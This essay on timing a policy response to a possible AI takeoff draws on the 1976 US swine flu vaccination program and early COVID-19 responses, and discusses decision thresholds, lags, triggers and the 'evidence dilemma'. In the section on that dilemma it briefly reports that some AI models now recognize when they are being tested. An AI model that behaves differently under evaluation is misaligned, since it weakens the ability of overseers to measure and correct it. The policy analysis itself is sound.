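# The 1976 swine flu program and early COVID-19 responses as precedents for timing a response to AI takeoff

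## Acting too early and acting too late

In 1976 the United States government set out to vaccinate its entire population against swine flu. A new influenza strain had appeared among soldiers at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey, and it resembled the strain behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. President Gerald Ford announced the program in March, about two months after the first cases. The pandemic never came. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, reports that some 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine. The Center for Disease Control suspended the program in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS), a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people.

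In early 2020 many governments arguably acted too late. Chinese authorities had reported an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan at the end of December, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. A few governments, including Taiwan's, immediately began checking travellers and tracing contacts. Many others waited while infections within their borders doubled every few days, then hurriedly closed schools, shops and workplaces in March. The British government did not tell people in England to stay at home until 23 March.

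In both 1976 and 2020, officials had only weak evidence that a fast-growing threat might be emerging. How should one judge whether they acted too early or too late?

A *premature response* is a burdensome measure taken before the evidence justifies it, or against a threat that does not arrive. The second case includes measures that good evidence supported at the time. A *belated response* comes after delay has made the harm larger or the remedy more drastic. A *false alarm* is a warning of a threat that does not materialize. It may do very little harm if nobody acts on it.

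### AI takeoff and its early signs

The same question has come up about artificial intelligence. An *AI takeoff* is a period in which AI systems speed up AI development so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use an older term, "intelligence explosion", in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a page of the same title from GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, such an explosion would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Software that could do their work would run in many copies at once and might add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These would help build better successors,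 which would enlarge the workforce again.

GovAI calls the evidence for this preliminary. The authors concede that scarce hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns to research could slow or stop the loop. They still want governments to draw up contingency plans before any acceleration starts. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, relays the concession from Olson's Axios story, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026).

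The start of a takeoff would be hard to tell from ordinary fast progress. In steady exponential growth the *doubling time* stays the same, however steep the curve looks, while in a takeoff it shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some measure of AI capability has just doubled in eight months. The next doubling also takes eight months if growth is steady, but if each doubling takes half as long as the last, the next three take four months, two and one. At month 8 the two cases are identical. At month 12 the accelerating measure is at 4 times its starting value and the steady one at about 2.8, a gap that a noisy measure could easily hide. By month 15 the figures are 16 and 3.7 and the gap is obvious, but most of the time for preparation has gone.

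The measures are also noisy. One common yardstick is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. The fullest public review of such evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It gives the best systems of 2025 a time horizon of just over two hours at a 50% success rate but only about 25 minutes at 80%, so the choice of success rate alone changes the result fivefold. The report also cites a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although the tools had slowed them by 19% on complex tasks. Newer tools may well do better, but the gap between impression and measurement still matters because much of the evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes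 from the companies' own accounts. For example, Anthropic reports, in a figure that GovAI repeats, that AI does 26% of the company's internal research with only high-level supervision.

Bengio and colleagues report little agreement on whether a takeoff is coming. In a pilot study, forecasters who specialize in AI gave a median probability of 20% that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Generalist forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. The review also describes four paths to 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up and considers plausible, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical analogue. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while DNA sequencing improved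 faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. An observer midway through either period would have seen rapid improvement but could not have told from it what would happen next.

The review covers evidence published before December 2025, and developers have reported much more automation since. It is also not fully independent of the paper on intelligence explosions, because Bengio chairs the review and co-wrote the paper, and several of the paper's authors also worked on the review.

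### What each choice can cost

Reduce the choice to acting at once or waiting, and let the threat be real or not. Four outcomes follow.

| | The threat is real | The threat does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Act at once** | The cost and side effects of the measure, plus whatever harm it fails to prevent. If it works well, people may call it an overreaction. | A premature response: money, side effects and attention for no benefit, and less trust in the next warning. |
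| **Wait** | A belated response: the harm that grew during the delay, and often a harsher remedy. | Almost nothing, though people may mistake luck for judgement. |

The losses from acting too early and acting too late are rarely equal, and this affects how likely a threat must be to justify acting. Let *C* be the cost of the measure, *p* the probability that the threat is real, and *H* the extra harm that waiting causes if it is. Assume that a government that waits will learn whether the threat is real and take the measure only if it is. Acting now brings a loss of *C* in every case. Waiting brings a loss of *C* + *H* with probability *p*, and otherwise none. Acting now therefore has the smaller expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the extra harm would be nine times the cost of the measure, the threshold is 10%, so a government can be right to act against a threat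 that will probably never arrive.

The formula makes both acting and waiting look better than they are, because a measure can fail even when the threat is real, and waiting seldom settles the question completely. *C* also includes more than money. Hansen and Tickner count unintended deaths among the costs of the 1976 program, along with the resources it drew away from other health risks.

### Growth, lag and triggers

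How large *H* becomes depends on how fast the threat grows. If infections double every three days, 100 of them become 3,200 in fifteen days and more than 100,000 in thirty. An epidemic's growth depends on its *reproduction number*, or R, the average number of people each infected person infects. When R is 2, ten cases lead to twenty more, and those lead to forty. If R stays below 1, the outbreak dies out. If each round of infection takes *T* days, the doubling time is roughly *T* × ln 2 / ln R. With five-day rounds, infections double every five days when R is 2 and in just over three days when R is 3.

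A *lag* is the time between a change and its appearance in the data, or between a decision and its effect. People fall ill some days after infection, then wait for a test, and the result takes time to reach the authorities. If this takes nine days in all and infections double every three days, new infections are already eight times the level reflected in today's reports. If the government then needs six days to agree on a measure and put it into force, the total lag is fifteen days, or five doublings, and new infections will be 32 times the level reflected in those reports when the measure takes effect. Lag can also make a working measure look like a failure, because reported cases go on rising for nine days after it begins to work.

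Waiting for certainty is dangerous when growth is fast and lags are long, so planners try to make some decisions in advance. A *trigger* is an observation, chosen beforehand, that starts, changes or stops a measure. For example, a health ministry might announce that it will close schools in any district where hospital admissions double within a week. A *staged response* is split into separate decisions, so that preparing does not commit anyone to full action. A government can buy vaccine in spring, for example, and decide in autumn whether to use it.

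Judging how much harm a delay caused requires a *counterfactual estimate*, a model's estimate of what would have happened if the decision had come at another time. For example, a model might estimate how many people would have died if a lockdown had begun a week earlier. No one can observe the true number, and the estimate depends on what the modellers assume about R, lag and how people would have behaved without an order.

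### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for more. It warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted the passage, which brought the term into the policy debate in the state where much of the industry is based. Bengio and colleagues still use it in the 2026 edition of the international report, in the executive summary, the introduction and the chapter on risk management.

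But their wording has shifted. In the 2026 introduction, policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", and in the executive summary they risk entrenching ineffective ones. The word "unnecessary" no longer appears in either statement. This usefully corrects the table above, in which an early response goes wrong only if the threat does not arrive. A government may be right about the threat but choose a measure that is useless or hard to withdraw. The authors also warn that waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society vulnerable.

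They trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers having information that outsiders lack. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and some models now recognize when they are being tested. Timing is harder still because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Even a correct forecast of capabilities would not settle when to act, because businesses and public services may adopt a new system quickly or slowly. Rules may come too early if they assume rapid adoption, or do too little if they assume slow adoption.

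The 2025 edition pointed to the early warning systems that companies and governments were building as a partial way out of the dilemma. Some of these systems trigger a particular safeguard when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The 2026 edition calls contingency planning across several scenarios essential, but it makes no specific policy recommendations. It also assigns no weights to the two sides of the dilemma and does not specify how probable a threat must be before officials act.

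Hansen and Tickner argue that regulators worry too much about false positives, their term for official action against a risk that later proves unreal, and too little about failures to act, partly because authorities can catch overregulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, where one winter without an epidemic showed that the danger had passed. It fits AI less well because no single season would convince everyone that a takeoff is not coming, so a mistaken measure might stay in place for a long time.

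### Why two famous cases cannot settle the matter

People remember the swine flu program as the mistake of acting too early and the lockdowns of 2020 as the mistake of acting too late. The two cases are flawed as evidence because they leave out the real threats that a prompt response contained and the false alarms that officials sensibly did not act on. Few people remember those cases, but without them nobody can tell how often a sign as weak as the one at Fort Dix comes before a disaster, or how often early action is worthwhile.

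Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They kept only those in which the authorities had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more on their scale) that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met both criteria: swine flu, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to permit food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn to guard against a blight that did much less damage than expected. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and the science remained unsettled for another third.

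From this they conclude that false positives are rare compared with failures to act, but the count does not support so broad a conclusion. The 88 cases came from writing that complained about needless precaution, and a sample of all precautionary measures might look quite different. Some of the unsettled third may prove to be false alarms, and they acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Their comparison group has a similar weakness, since the agency's earlier volume of case studies contained only failures to act. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. The count does support the narrower conclusion that swine flu is an unusually clear example of a false alarm, which makes it a doubtful guide to ordinary early warnings.

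*Outcome bias* means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still decided badly. Hansen and Tickner list the 1976 program among their four genuine false positives, but they also write that, given the science of the time and the stakes, "it is not at all obvious" that the decision was wrong. These judgements are consistent, because "false positive" describes what the virus did, and officials had to decide before they knew that. The governments of early 2020 should be judged the same way. The epidemic's arrival does not prove that they should have expected it in January, so we have to ask what information had reached them by then and what they could still have done about it.

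## Fort Dix, 1976: from one Army camp to a plan to vaccinate everyone

Training resumed at Fort Dix on 5 January 1976 after the Christmas break. Several thousand new recruits arrived in bitter cold, slept in crowded quarters and soon fell ill with fevers and coughs. The camp's doctor suspected an adenovirus, a common cause of respiratory illness in barracks, because a laboratory had found one in two sick soldiers. Martin Goldfield, New Jersey's chief epidemiologist, thought it was influenza. Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), report that Goldfield bet on his diagnosis and that the Army doctor sent throat samples to the state laboratory to settle it. Goldfield won the bet when the laboratory found influenza.

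The fullest account of how the program came about is a book by Richard Neustadt, a Harvard scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician there. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, asked them to write it. They interviewed as many participants as they could reach, but only after the pandemic had failed to appear, so hindsight may have influenced what people told them.

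Most of the viruses in the samples were A/Victoria, the usual flu strain that winter. The state laboratory could not identify a few of them, and Goldfield sent those to the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. On 4 February Private David Lewis, a recruit, left his sickbed for a five-mile night march, collapsed and died. He too had carried the unknown virus. On the evening of 12 February Walter Dowdle, the head of CDC's virus laboratory, told his superiors that it was swine flu.

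David Sencer, CDC's director, called in Goldfield, the Army and the federal agencies responsible for flu research and vaccine licensing for a meeting on 14 February. Everyone agreed that the evidence could not show whether the virus was about to cause a pandemic or was an animal virus that had infected a few people and would go no further. They decided to look for more cases and avoid publicity in the meantime, but within days CDC feared a leak and called a press conference. On 20 February, *The New York Times* raised the possibility on its front page that the 1918 virus had returned.

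### What the search found

Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), two of whom had represented the Army at the 14 February meeting, describe the Army's search in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*. Between that day and 24 February, doctors took throat washings from 95 feverish patients at the camp. They found the Victoria strain in 55 and swine flu in none. But blood that a separate program had stored from a sample of hospitalized recruits, to track adenovirus, revealed eight earlier cases of swine flu. With the five men from whom laboratories had grown the virus, this made thirteen cases, including Lewis.

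Twelve of the thirteen were recruits, and they came from nine different training companies. The men investigators interviewed had not been near pigs for at least six months, and men in different units did not know one another. The virus must therefore have spread from person to person, through many others who did not become ill enough to be hospitalized.

To estimate how many recruits had been infected, the Army tested their blood for antibodies. In March 1976 it put the number at up to 500, the figure Neustadt and Fineberg give. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), a retrospective by Sencer, the CDC director, and Millar, who managed the program there, puts it at more than 200. Gaydos and colleagues estimate about 230, or about 142 if only the cases with laboratory-grown virus count as certain. Officials had the highest figure when they met in March, but even the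 lowest would have been remarkable, because doctors had reported fewer than four such cases since the late 1920s among people without contact with pigs.

The search found no sign of spread outside the camp. By 19 March doctors had confirmed flu in 301 people in and around New Jersey, all with the Victoria strain. State epidemiologists elsewhere found a handful of people with swine flu, but all had been near pigs except one doubtful case in Virginia. The World Health Organization (WHO) knew of no cases abroad.

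The virus had apparently died out at Fort Dix as well, meaning that R had fallen below 1 inside the camp. The last known patient entered hospital on 9 February, and recruits who arrived at the end of the month showed no sign of infection, although the final tests on them came too late for the March meeting. This was weak evidence of how the virus would behave in a city. The Army kept recruits in their company areas for two weeks and on the post for four, so the virus may have had few chances to reach anyone else.

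### Why the experts still worried

Flu of this type had largely stopped circulating among people by about 1930, so officials assumed that almost nobody under 50 was immune. Blood tests at Fort Dix fit this assumption. About nine in ten people over 51 who gave blood at the camp's clinic had antibodies, compared with at most 6% of those under 25. Flu vaccination normally concentrated on the elderly and the chronically ill, but this time the young lacked protection, and young adults had died in unusual numbers in 1918.

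The Fort Dix virus also differed from the Victoria strain in both of the surface proteins that the immune system mainly uses to recognize flu. Virologists call a change this large an antigenic shift. The two previous shifts, in 1957 and 1968, had each brought a pandemic, and leading experts assumed that another shift would do the same. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010), a history of the international response, describes a conference of flu researchers at Rougemont, Switzerland, in January 1976. Just weeks before the discovery at Fort Dix, they had concluded that finding a new subtype was enough by itself to justify a global alert.

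The comparison with 1918 made the possible harm seem enormous. Sencer put American deaths in that pandemic at 450,000, and later estimates are higher. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, a review of government planning, gives 546,000. No laboratory test could show whether the Fort Dix virus was as dangerous, and there were reasons to doubt that it was. Many victims in 1918 had died of bacterial pneumonia, which antibiotics could treat by 1976. The virus had been mild when it last circulated in the 1920s, and the twelve survivors at Fort Dix had symptoms much like those of other flu patients. But one of the thirteen patients had died, and nobody would promise that the disease would be mild.

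Some experts already expected a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected flu specialists, argued in *The New York Times* on 13 February that pandemics came every eleven years. He cited 1946, 1957 and 1968, which made the next one due in 1979. Those dates give only two intervals, which is weak evidence for a law. A second theory held that old flu viruses return once enough people without immunity have been born. In 1973, two doctors had used this theory to predict a swine-type virus between about 1985 and 1991. Neither theory predicted a pandemic in 1976. They made a new swine flu seem unsurprising, but they gave no reason to think this one would spread.

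The experts also remembered that vaccine had come too late in both 1957 and 1968. This time they seemed to have caught the virus months before the next flu season. Despite the quiet spring, some feared that the virus was spreading unnoticed and would erupt in the autumn. Sencer and Millar point out that flu broke out at Fort Riley, an Army post in Kansas, in April 1918 but did not become widespread until late summer.

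### The odds nobody argued about

On 10 March Sencer presented the evidence to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), outside experts who recommended each year which flu vaccine to make and who should get it. The committee was formally independent, but Sencer controlled its membership, staff and agenda.

Nobody at the meeting thought the chance of a pandemic was negligible. Kilbourne, who attended although his term as a member had not begun, thought one very likely. Most of the others later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance between 2% and 20%. They did not debate these figures at the meeting because the figures rested on personal judgement, not scientific fact.

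With the threshold *C*/(*C* + *H*), a 20% chance justifies acting early if waiting would cause more than four times as much extra harm as the measure costs, while a 2% chance justifies it only if the extra harm is more than 49 times the cost. So two members who agreed on every fact about Fort Dix could still have disagreed about whether a national campaign was worthwhile.

It was also unclear what the percentages referred to, since a virus can spread widely and still be mild. Some members may have applied the same figure separately to the chance of spread and the chance of severe disease. If the two were independent, the chance of a pandemic that was both widespread and severe was 1 in 2,500 when each was 2%, and 1 in 25 when each was 20%. Because the members never compared their estimates, nobody had to explain what his figure meant.

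### The eggs and Alexander's question

There was little time for such a discussion. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs from special flocks, and they had just finished making the Victoria vaccine for the coming winter. They normally slaughtered the roosters at this point, and according to Sencer and Millar, production could not then resume for several months. A swine flu vaccine would also need trials and safety tests before the autumn, so the companies needed an answer within about two weeks.

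But the egg supply only forced a decision about whether to manufacture the vaccine. No one could be vaccinated before summer, when the first doses would be ready.

Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, wanted to separate the decision to prepare the vaccine from the decision to give it. He believed that doctors should be reluctant to put foreign material into the human body, especially into 200 million bodies. Harold Schmeck of *The New York Times*, who was in the room, recalled Alexander asking at what point, given the progress of the preparations and the disease, the government should stop preparing to immunize everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody gave him a trigger for that switch.

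Alexander spoke mildly and was known for caution, and some of his colleagues later recalled only vaguely that he had mentioned stockpiling. Goldfield and a colleague from New Jersey also wanted to separate making the vaccine from giving it, but Sencer did not encourage them to elaborate. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar mention only that one member wanted the vaccine "stockpiled, not given". They leave out the more useful half of Alexander's question, which was what evidence should change the plan.

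Sencer had discussed a stockpile with his staff the day before, and they had rejected it. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune, whereas flu makes people ill within a few days of infection. If cases doubled every three days, for example, they would multiply about 25-fold before the first people vaccinated had full protection. Clinics, doctors and volunteers would also need time to start work. Meanwhile, air passengers would carry the virus around the country. The staff called this "jet spread", and the phrase came up again whenever anyone in Washington suggested waiting.

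They also worried about blame. John Seal, who represented the federal flu research institute, recalled that either he or Harry Meyer, the head of the vaccine-licensing bureau, had warned Sencer about storing the vaccine. If a pandemic came, people would hear that the government had made a vaccine that could have saved lives and then put it in a refrigerator. CDC's staff also expected that if no pandemic came, the public would accuse them of crying wolf and wasting money.

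The medical objections are good reasons to start vaccinating before a pandemic begins. But they did not require the government to commit in March to autumn injections regardless of what it learned in between. It could have ordered the vaccine, organized the clinics, and set a date in late summer to decide whether to open them.

According to its minutes, the committee agreed that production "must proceed" and that there should be a plan for giving the vaccine, but it did not decide whether to carry out the plan.

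### One memorandum, one decision

Sencer decided within three days. By 13 March he and an aide had written a nine-page memorandum to the health secretary, David Mathews, which he intended to reach President Ford. He set out four options, described the choice as "go or no go" and insisted that the government decide immediately.

| Option | How people would get the vaccine | New federal spending |
|---|---|---|
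| **No action** | Companies would make what they expected to sell, and people would decide for themselves | None proposed |
| **Minimum response** | Mainly through existing services, with federal purchases for 58 million beneficiaries such as Medicare patients | Up to $40 million |
| **Government program** | Through state health departments, with the federal government buying the vaccine | $190 million |
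| **Combined approach** (recommended) | Through state programs, private doctors and volunteers, with the federal government buying the vaccine | About $134 million |

The options differ in who would pay and who would give the injections. None was to make the vaccine first and decide later whether to use it. Sencer had tied the decision to vaccinate, which could wait, to the decision to make the vaccine, which could not, so the deadline for the eggs became the deadline for the whole program. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the memorandum looked designed to force a favorable answer, since no administration could safely reject it and then see it leak. Sencer's colleagues doubted he had planned it that way and believed he was simply making the strongest case he could.

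Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" that swine flu would be widespread in 1976–77 but gave no probability. That phrase is hard to reconcile with private estimates of 2% to 20%. Sencer and Millar maintain that CDC deliberately underemphasized 1918 and that someone on Mathews's staff brought up the 1918 pandemic with the White House. But the second fact listed in the memorandum is that the new virus was related to the one linked to 450,000 American deaths in 1918–1919. Sencer did not claim that the new virus would be as deadly, but he left readers to consider the possibility.

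At a meeting on 15 March, Mathews asked for the probability of a pandemic, and James Dickson, a senior health official, told him that it was unknown. Mathews reasoned that "unknown" must at least mean more than zero, and that this was enough to act on, because no politician could tell voters after a disaster that he had chosen not to act when the risk was only 2% or 5%. That morning he wrote to the budget director that there was evidence that "there will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall". He added that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. This was double the half million deaths he gave for 1918, to allow for a larger population. Five days earlier, most of the government's advisers had privately thought a pandemic unlikely.

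### Ford and Congress agree

The idea of deciding in two steps came up again at the White House, where James Cavanaugh, a domestic policy aide, asked about ordering the vaccine at once and choosing later how to distribute it. Someone at the health department told him this wouldn't work because air travel could spread the flu too quickly, and he did not press the point. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make the President decide twice when he already had plenty to decide. Another adviser called the memorandum "a gun to our head" because it would leak if Ford turned it down.

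On 22 March Ford's advisers warned him that he could not win politically. He would look alarmist if no pandemic came, and whatever he did would seem inadequate if one came. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, supported Sencer's plan but refused to put a number on the risk, although he once mentioned odds of "one to 99". Ford said later that he would always rather be ahead of the curve than behind it, but he wanted to hear from scientists outside the government before he decided.

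Ford met the scientists two days later, including Kilbourne, Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. Salk and Sabin had developed the two polio vaccines and seldom agreed. Alexander was not on the list. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to speak to him alone. Several of the scientists thought that he had already decided and that they were there for show. One later regretted not telling him to hold back the injections until the threat was certain.

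Ford took the silence as unanimity. With Salk and Sabin beside him, he told reporters that he would ask Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States". That evening CBS News, whose sources included experts at CDC, reported that some doctors and public health officials thought the program premature but were afraid to say so openly.

Congress approved the money quickly, the House on 5 April by 354 votes to 12 and the Senate on 9 April by 61 to 7. The House then accepted the Senate's changes, and Ford signed the bill on 15 April. Sencer and Millar give the program's budget as $137 million, slightly more than Ford requested. Cooper told Congress he wanted to vaccinate 95% of the population, or about 200 million people, although specialists at CDC had never expected to vaccinate more than 150 million.

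Alexander tried again when the committee met in early May. He suggested that the final decision to vaccinate might wait for another outbreak, but most members still opposed a stockpile. Later that month Sabin, who had stood beside Ford in March, publicly called for a stockpile. Injections began on 1 October, although there had been no further outbreak.

### Why the World Health Organization advised waiting

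No other country planned anything comparable. WHO had sent three observers to the March meeting in Atlanta, and at first they saw the danger much as the Americans did. One of them, Paul Bres, said there that vaccination was probably the safest course. But after Ford's announcement, an unnamed WHO official told reporters that the organization was "surprised" by the American plan. According to Dehner, American officials put heavy pressure on WHO, which endorsed the plan a day later.

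The endorsement did not lead to the same advice for other countries. On 7 and 8 April, flu experts from fifteen countries met in Geneva and recommended closer surveillance and contingency plans. For countries able to make a swine flu vaccine, they listed "storage in bulk" as the first option, adding it to the ordinary flu vaccine as the second, and giving it on its own, as the Americans mainly intended, as the third.

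The experts had slightly more evidence than the Americans did in March. Another month had passed without a new outbreak, and British researchers had deliberately infected six volunteers with the Fort Dix virus. One became moderately ill, two had mild symptoms and three had none. This was weak evidence that the disease was mild, because six people is a very small sample and the researchers had first grown the virus in eggs several times, which tends to weaken it.

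Dehner attributes the advice mainly to the limited capacity of WHO's member states to produce vaccine. American companies dominated the world market and made more than 156 million doses by mid-December. The manufacturer of nearly all British flu vaccine made about a million doses a year and might have reached three million by running its factory around the clock. Many countries could make none. D. A. Henderson, the American who led WHO's smallpox campaign, wrote in 1979 that the advice had been "borne of necessity". The experts could either alarm people for whom they had no vaccine or stress that the disease seemed mild and wait. They also feared that some countries would turn to live-virus vaccines, which were cheaper and easier to produce, but whose weakened virus might spread to other people and become dangerous again.

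The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. It relies heavily on the recollections of American officials, several of whom had helped plan the vaccination program and had an interest in showing that other countries would have done the same if they could. Dehner names France and Japan as possible exceptions that could have produced vaccine quickly, but neither launched a campaign like the American one. Dowdle, who helped draft the Geneva recommendations, told Dehner that he agreed with them for a different reason. He thought even poor surveillance should have detected something by April if the virus was spreading.

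Waiting was also risky, because WHO was relying on surveillance to show when countries should start using their vaccine, and flu experts had acknowledged in January that monitoring was poor or absent in much of the developing world. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics had peaked less than six months after discovery. Dehner argues that if the Fort Dix virus had spread in the same way, countries with vaccine in bulk storage would have struggled to deliver it in time, and those that had waited to begin production would have had no chance of doing so.

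## What the 1976 program cost and why it stopped

Congress had approved the money by mid-April, and officials hoped to start vaccinating in July. The day after Ford's announcement, they had decided to plan on one dose per person, including children, mainly because they doubted clinics could get children to come back for a second injection. Neustadt and Fineberg report that several outside scientists asked for the field trials to also test two doses in children. The planners left this out, and the trials, which began on 21 April with thousands of volunteers, tested only single doses.

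The results, which officials presented in June, were bad for anyone under 18. Manufacturers had made one vaccine from whole killed virus and another from killed virus that they had split apart. A single dose of the whole-virus vaccine immunized children but caused reactions that ranged from sore arms to high fever. The split-virus vaccine caused few reactions, but one dose was not enough to immunize children. A second set of trials, which lasted until November, showed that two doses of the split-virus vaccine would work, but by then there was only enough vaccine for about one child in twelve.

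This was a serious gap, because children had been the main spreaders of flu in earlier pandemics. Officials had an emergency plan, which they kept quiet. One told Neustadt and Fineberg that if a pandemic came, officials would give children the whole-virus vaccine and accept the fevers.

### Who would pay for injuries

By June a dispute over liability was holding up the vaccine for adults too. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award to an infant who caught polio after receiving a vaccine made by Wyeth. The company had packed a printed warning in its shipping cartons, but the court held that it had not adequately warned the person at risk. Experts had testified that the vaccine had not caused the infant's polio. Manufacturers concluded that they might have to pay for injuries in programs they could not control.

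In January 1976, before the outbreak at Fort Dix, CDC staff drafted a proposal for the government to bear the cost of vaccine injuries. Sencer and Millar recall that the Surgeon General's office returned it with the handwritten note "This is not a problem."

After the March decision, government lawyers tried to solve the liability problem with a contract under which the government would take over the duty to warn people about the vaccine's risks. But the law forbade agencies to promise money that Congress had not approved, so the contract could not cover whatever damages the courts might award. On 24 May Merrell, the smallest of the four manufacturers, broke off negotiations. The plan relied on it for a quarter of the vaccine. A month later the insurance industry's representative in Washington told health officials that no company would insure the manufacturers, whose existing cover would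 end on 30 June.

The insurers worried less about the vaccine itself than about the cost of defending lawsuits, including baseless ones. In a group of 200 million people, many would fall ill by coincidence within weeks of being vaccinated, and some would blame the injection. No earlier program was large enough to show how many would sue, so the insurers could not set a price. The health department had dealt only with the manufacturers and had never asked the insurers what they would do. Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, later called this an important lesson. Meanwhile, the manufacturers kept producing vaccine in bulk but refused to bottle it.

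The delay gave Ford a reason to reconsider the program. On 19 July he asked Cooper whether anything about the disease had changed since March. Cooper answered that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the danger was shrinking with each week that brought no new cases, but nobody had given Ford a figure in March, so he had no earlier estimate to lower. Ford decided to continue the program.

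Congress was unwilling to help insurers and drug companies until a different disease frightened its members. In early August newspapers reported that men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia were dying of a respiratory illness, which the press named Legionnaires' disease. For about four days swine flu seemed a possible cause, and a House subcommittee quickly approved a liability bill. On 5 August CDC announced that the illness was not flu, and the full committee stopped work on the bill. But the Senate passed its own version on 10 August, and the House then approved it before members had copies to read. Ford signed it on 12 August.

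Under the new law, injured people would claim against the federal government, which could then sue a manufacturer or anyone else at fault. Sencer and Millar write that the government "quickly capitulated" to the industry, but the dispute had taken up most of the program's summer, from May to August. They also believe the dispute led the public to suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine, which is plausible but hard to check. Gallup reported at the end of August that 93% of Americans had heard of the program and 53% intended to be vaccinated, compared with Cooper's goal of 95%.

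The law took effect only with the new fiscal year, so vaccination could not begin before 1 October.

### Ten weeks of injections

More than a million adults received the vaccine in the first ten days. On 11 October, three people over 70, all with heart disease, died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic. The county coroner told television reporters that a bad batch of vaccine was one possible explanation, and nine states suspended vaccination.

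Millar replied for CDC that out of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74, ten to twelve died on an ordinary day. At that rate, if clinics vaccinated a million people of that age, 100 to 120 would die within a day even if the vaccine were harmless. Laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the batch, Ford had his own injection on television on 14 October, and the states resumed vaccinating. CDC's surveillance staff had expected coincidental deaths like these, but the agency had not warned the public, partly because officials feared that a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

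Despite the scare, 2.4 million people were vaccinated that week. The weekly number rose to 6.4 million in the second week of November, then fell to 2.3 million in the second week of December, before the government halted the program. By then there had been only one new case of swine flu without a clear link to pigs, in Missouri. Children were still mostly excluded, and private doctors gave just 15% of the injections. Local commitment also varied widely. Some small states vaccinated up to 80% of their adults, with Delaware the highest. New York City's health officials doubted that a pandemic was coming. They took the federal money and waited for signs of one, and the city reached only about 10%.

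### How investigators found the side effect

In the third week of November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with spreading paralysis after vaccination. He recognized Guillain-Barré syndrome as a possible side effect because he had just heard about it on a training cassette for family doctors. Denton Peterson, the state's immunization officer, called CDC, where a surveillance physician showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature anyway and found earlier reports. Within a week he knew of three more cases, one of them fatal. By the time he called again, CDC was learning of three cases in Alabama.

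These reports could not show that the vaccine was responsible, because GBS also occurs without it. The Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?* puts the usual rate at 0.4 to 4 cases per 100,000 people a year. At a rate of 2, about 90 of any 40 million people would develop GBS in any six weeks. Investigators therefore had to show that vaccinated people were developing GBS more often than that, and that the difference was not due to doctors looking harder for it in vaccinated patients.

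CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states, and the early results pointed to a higher risk among the vaccinated. Some experts Sencer consulted were not convinced. But everyone who received the vaccine had to sign a consent form that described its risks, and officials could not describe a risk they had not yet measured. On 16 December Sencer telephoned Cooper, who then called Jonas Salk. Salk reluctantly agreed that the program should stop. Cooper told Ford, and the government announced the suspension that afternoon.

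CDC then searched for cases nationwide. Its main study, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979), by Schonberger and colleagues, counted 1,098 people who developed GBS between October 1976 and January 1977. Of these, 532 had recently received the vaccine and 543 had not. The rest were vaccinated after they fell ill or had unknown vaccination status. So vaccinated people, roughly a fifth of the population, accounted for about half the cases. Few children were vaccinated and children seldom get GBS, which could distort that comparison, but the rate was also significantly higher among the vaccinated in every adult age group.

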